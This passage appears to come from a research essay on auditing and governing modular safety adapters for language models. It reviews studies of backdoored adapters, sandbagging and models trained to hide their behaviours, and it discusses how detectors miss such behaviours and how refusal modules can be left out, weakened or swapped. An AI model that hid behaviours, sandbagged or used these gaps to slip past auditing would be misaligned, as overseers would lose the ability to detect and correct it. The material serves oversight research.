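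They also tried to find out what had changed in released models without knowing what to look for. They ran a million conversations through three models and examined the conversations that activated each direction most strongly. This suggested that Qwen 2.5 had learned to use a lot of emoji. In a follow-up test, it used them in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But the method can reveal only behaviour that occurs in the chosen conversations, so it would miss a backdoor if none of them contained its trigger.

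After someone merges an adapter into a model's weights, anyone with the original model can recover the update, apart from rounding errors, by subtracting the original weights from the merged ones. Keeping the adapter separate makes this subtraction unnecessary, so it helps inspection most when outsiders can't get the original weights.

### Running the model with and without the module

If two runs differ only in the module, any consistent difference in behaviour comes from it. This comparison captures the module's effect on the whole network, including interactions that are hard to predict from its weights.

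Fine-tuning can leave detectable traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary training text and averaged the difference in their activations over the first five tokens. For one model, which had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, the difference corresponded to words such as "cat" and "kitty".

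In tests on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, an AI agent that could see how each model differed from its original identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times better. The method can be used on any fine-tuned model whose original is available. However, all 33 models had very narrow training, and mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the trace that training left. A module trained on varied examples of good conduct may therefore be much harder to read.

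### Asking the model what has changed

An overseer can also attach a second adapter that makes the model describe its own fine-tuning. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) made thousands of rank-1 adapters, each making a model bring up a particular topic when the prompt contained a secret code. It then trained one more adapter to make the model name the topic. With 100 new topics on Qwen3-4B, the model's answers scored 4.76 out of 5, while a guess based on 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The method also worked on higher-rank adapters and, less reliably, on full fine-tuning. But it scored only 1.25 on models trained on news stories, and a version trained to name the secret codes got none of 100 right.

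Training on more varied behaviour helps. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained such an adapter for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they were trained not to admit. An investigating agent that had the adapter and was allowed ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

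Models with the adapter often reported behaviours they didn't have but that had appeared in the adapter's training. Shenoy and colleagues also looked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Two models that sandbagged reported something like it in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't sandbag. The adapter is better suited to suggesting what to investigate than to deciding whether a model has a particular behaviour.

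Unintended changes are harder for a model to report than planted ones. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 published adapters for two models, many made for purposes unrelated to safety. They measured how each adapter changed the model's answers to 1,523 harmful prompts, then trained an introspection adapter to make the model classify its own change as safer, riskier or neither.

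Their design processes the output of the original weights and the contribution of the published adapter separately. On the hardest test with Qwen3-14B, this scored 32.5 on a measure that gives all five possible answers equal weight, while adding the two together first scored 17.5. This is a good technical reason to keep adapters unmerged. The reports were still unreliable. With new adapters and new kinds of harm, they gave the correct direction of change 56.3% of the time for Qwen and 51.9% for Gemma. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%.

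### What a clean module leaves unchecked

These methods mainly detect changes, so they are much weaker at finding dispositions the model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two hidden behaviours. Models described them in 22% and 26% of their answers when fine-tuning added the behaviours after the introspection adapter had been trained, but in only 8% and 10% when the behaviours were already in the original model.

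Paul came across a natural example in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which complied with some hateful or violent requests presented as educational, even with a healthy adapter attached. The problem came from the original model, so even a perfect reading of the adapter would not have revealed it.

Comparing the model with and without a module also covers only the prompts that someone tries. Suppose a module causes no bad answers on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts. The true rate on prompts of that kind is probably below about 0.3%, which could still mean 3,000 bad answers in a million conversations. That estimate doesn't apply to unusual prompts, which can matter a lot, as the hidden triggers found by Dubiński and colleagues show. Lelle's behavioural test separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly when its prompts included words related to the trigger. Without such words, it missed 13% to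 17% of the backdoored adapters when set to raise no false alarms.

### Does the label match the test?

People who choose modules from a list will probably rely on the modules' names. But an "honesty module" might have passed only a test of common misconceptions, which shows little about whether the model flatters its users or admits its own mistakes.

The label "safety" is also too broad. Wang and colleagues describe the directions behind their SAILS adapter as a safety subspace, but their safety tests consist of harmful requests, some with jailbreaks. The tests don't measure whether the model deceives people or pursues harmful goals during a long task, so "refuses harmful requests" would be a more accurate label.

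Paul's unhelpful adapters show how a test can miss a change in values. Training had clearly altered the weights, but the results of a test of harmful requests barely changed, because that test doesn't measure helpfulness. An adapter's label should at least list the original model, the strength of the adapter, the tests and their results, and any other modules attached during testing.

### Who controls a removable part?

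A developer can undo full fine-tuning by restoring a saved copy of the old weights, but this also discards every later change. With separate modules, the developer can remove a faulty module and keep the others, provided that nobody trained the others with it attached.

Making a module easy to remove also makes it easier to lose by accident. Whoever runs the model decides whether to load the module, which version to use and how strongly to apply it. A software update could leave it out, and people might not notice, because a model without its refusal adapter still writes good emails and code.

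A safety module applied at the wrong strength can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a model refuses when an internal signal is above 1, and the module adds 1.2 to that signal on a harmful prompt where it would otherwise be zero. The model refuses with the module at full strength, but at half strength the signal is only 0.6 and the model doesn't refuse. Halving a module's strength may therefore remove much more than half of its protection.

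Another risk is that someone may replace a module with one from an untrusted source. Automatic repair is not yet reliable, as NeWTral's mixed results on adapters from a public hub show.

The harm from a missing module depends on what the module does. Forgetting to attach the virology module in the GRAM model that Roland and colleagues built gives an approved laboratory a less useful model, while forgetting a refusal module makes the model less safe for everyone. It is therefore better to put dangerous abilities in removable modules and build refusals into the core. The provider must then make sure not to attach a restricted module for the wrong user.

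When a model runs on a company's own servers, ordinary users can't detach the module, so safety depends on the company's staff and security. When the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can detach it. Refusals can also be removed from ordinary public models, as Wei and colleagues showed, but with a separate module, removing them takes less skill or can happen by mistake.

### Merging, signing and testing

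Developers can merge a safety adapter into the model's weights so that nobody accidentally runs the model without it. They then have one set of weights to distribute, with no setting that turns the protection off. But the adapter becomes harder to replace or adjust, and outsiders who lack the original weights can no longer examine it separately. Someone who has the original weights can still undo the change, and later fine-tuning can still weaken the protection. Merging makes most sense for protections that every user should have.

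A digital signature helps against substitution by letting software check that a module comes from a particular publisher and hasn't been altered since. But a publisher can sign a faulty module, and a signature on one file doesn't cover how strongly the module is applied or the other parts of the system. A signed list of all the parts and their strengths would cover more, provided that the software won't start the model when something is missing. Signatures still do less to restrain a dishonest operator than to protect a careful one, because whoever controls the software can switch the check off.

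Testing the assembled model catches interference between modules, but ten modules that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, even at fixed strengths. Providers can instead allow only a few combinations and test each one.

Several layers of protection also reduce the dependence on any one module. A refusal module and a separate filter that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together miss 1% if their failures are unrelated, but 10% if they fail on the same requests. In Lelle's experiments on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the weight detector caught every backdoored adapter that the behavioural test had missed. But it was unreliable on the larger model, where an overseer would have had to depend mostly on the behavioural test.

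A check on weights and a check on activations can use unrelated directions and still miss the same adapter, for instance if both learned from the same kinds of training. Paul argues that the two checks are unlikely to share blind spots because their directions are almost at right angles, but this doesn't follow. The only way to find out is to test them together on adapters that neither has seen.

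### Who should choose which values are switched on?

Providers already give different people different limits on the same model. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 sends certain requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model. This safeguard changes which model answers rather than exchanging values inside one. Still, the company decided who would get which limits, and worked with the US government on the restricted release. Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to catch some harmless requests as well. They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

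The main argument for a fixed common core is that it protects people who have no say in the settings. The victim of a cyberattack didn't choose the attacker's modules. A customer talking to a company's chatbot usually can't see whether its honesty module is on, and the company may profit from turning it off. A fixed core also makes it clearer who is responsible when something goes wrong, and it leaves fewer combinations of modules to test.

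The argument for adjustable modules is that no single set of rules suits everyone. A vaccine researcher may need answers that a provider reasonably withholds from the public, and PALETTE's adapters serve this kind of user. Parents may want extra limits for children, and people in different cultures disagree about manners, religion and politics. If one company makes all these choices, it imposes its judgement on a great many people.

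Asking who a choice could harm can settle much of this disagreement. Users can reasonably choose a model's tone or tell it to avoid certain subjects. They have a much weaker claim to switch off its refusal to help with serious harm to others, and a business has a weak claim to make a model deceive its own customers. Flattery is a harder case because a user may freely ask for it and still make worse decisions as a result.

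Values designated as core can still change, because an adapter for an adjustable trait can alter any behaviour that depends on the weights it modifies. Tang and colleagues' flattery vector, for example, also made a Llama model easier to attack. Providers would have to recheck the core values with every adjustable module they allow.

The power to exchange modules also needs limits. One person with access to a provider's settings could change the values of every running copy at once, perhaps without users noticing. This would be harder if the provider required several people to approve each change, kept a record that outsiders could inspect, and told users when the settings changed. These precautions matter for any model, but they are more urgent when values are stored in exchangeable modules, because changing them takes little time and effort.

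### Benefits, risks and evidence

| Possible benefit | Matching risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the module's weights | The detector may fail on another model or training method, and it can't clear the rest of the network | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues: no errors on three small models. Lelle: AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.65 on a larger model. Paul: AUC 0.00 on another kind of adapter |
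| Compare the model with and without the module | Untested prompts may bring out other behaviour | Minder and colleagues: clear traces in 33 narrowly trained models, mostly removed by mixed data |
| Have the model describe the change | False reports, and weak detection of older dispositions | Shenoy and colleagues: 59% success on AuditBench, but much lower reporting rates for behaviours in the original model. Yoshida and colleagues: 52% to 56% accuracy in the hardest test |
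| Withdraw a faulty module | Someone can omit, replace or wrongly scale a good one | Exact removal follows from the arithmetic of a frozen model. The risks follow from who controls the software, and these studies didn't measure how often such failures happen |
| Give different users different modules | A module may weaken shared protections, or reach the wrong user | Roland and colleagues: separate control of knowledge, not values. Tang and colleagues: a flattery vector also weakened refusals |
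| Give each module a clear name | The name may claim more than the tests measured | Wang and colleagues: "safety" tested through harmful requests. Paul: a harmful-request test barely registered lost helpfulness |
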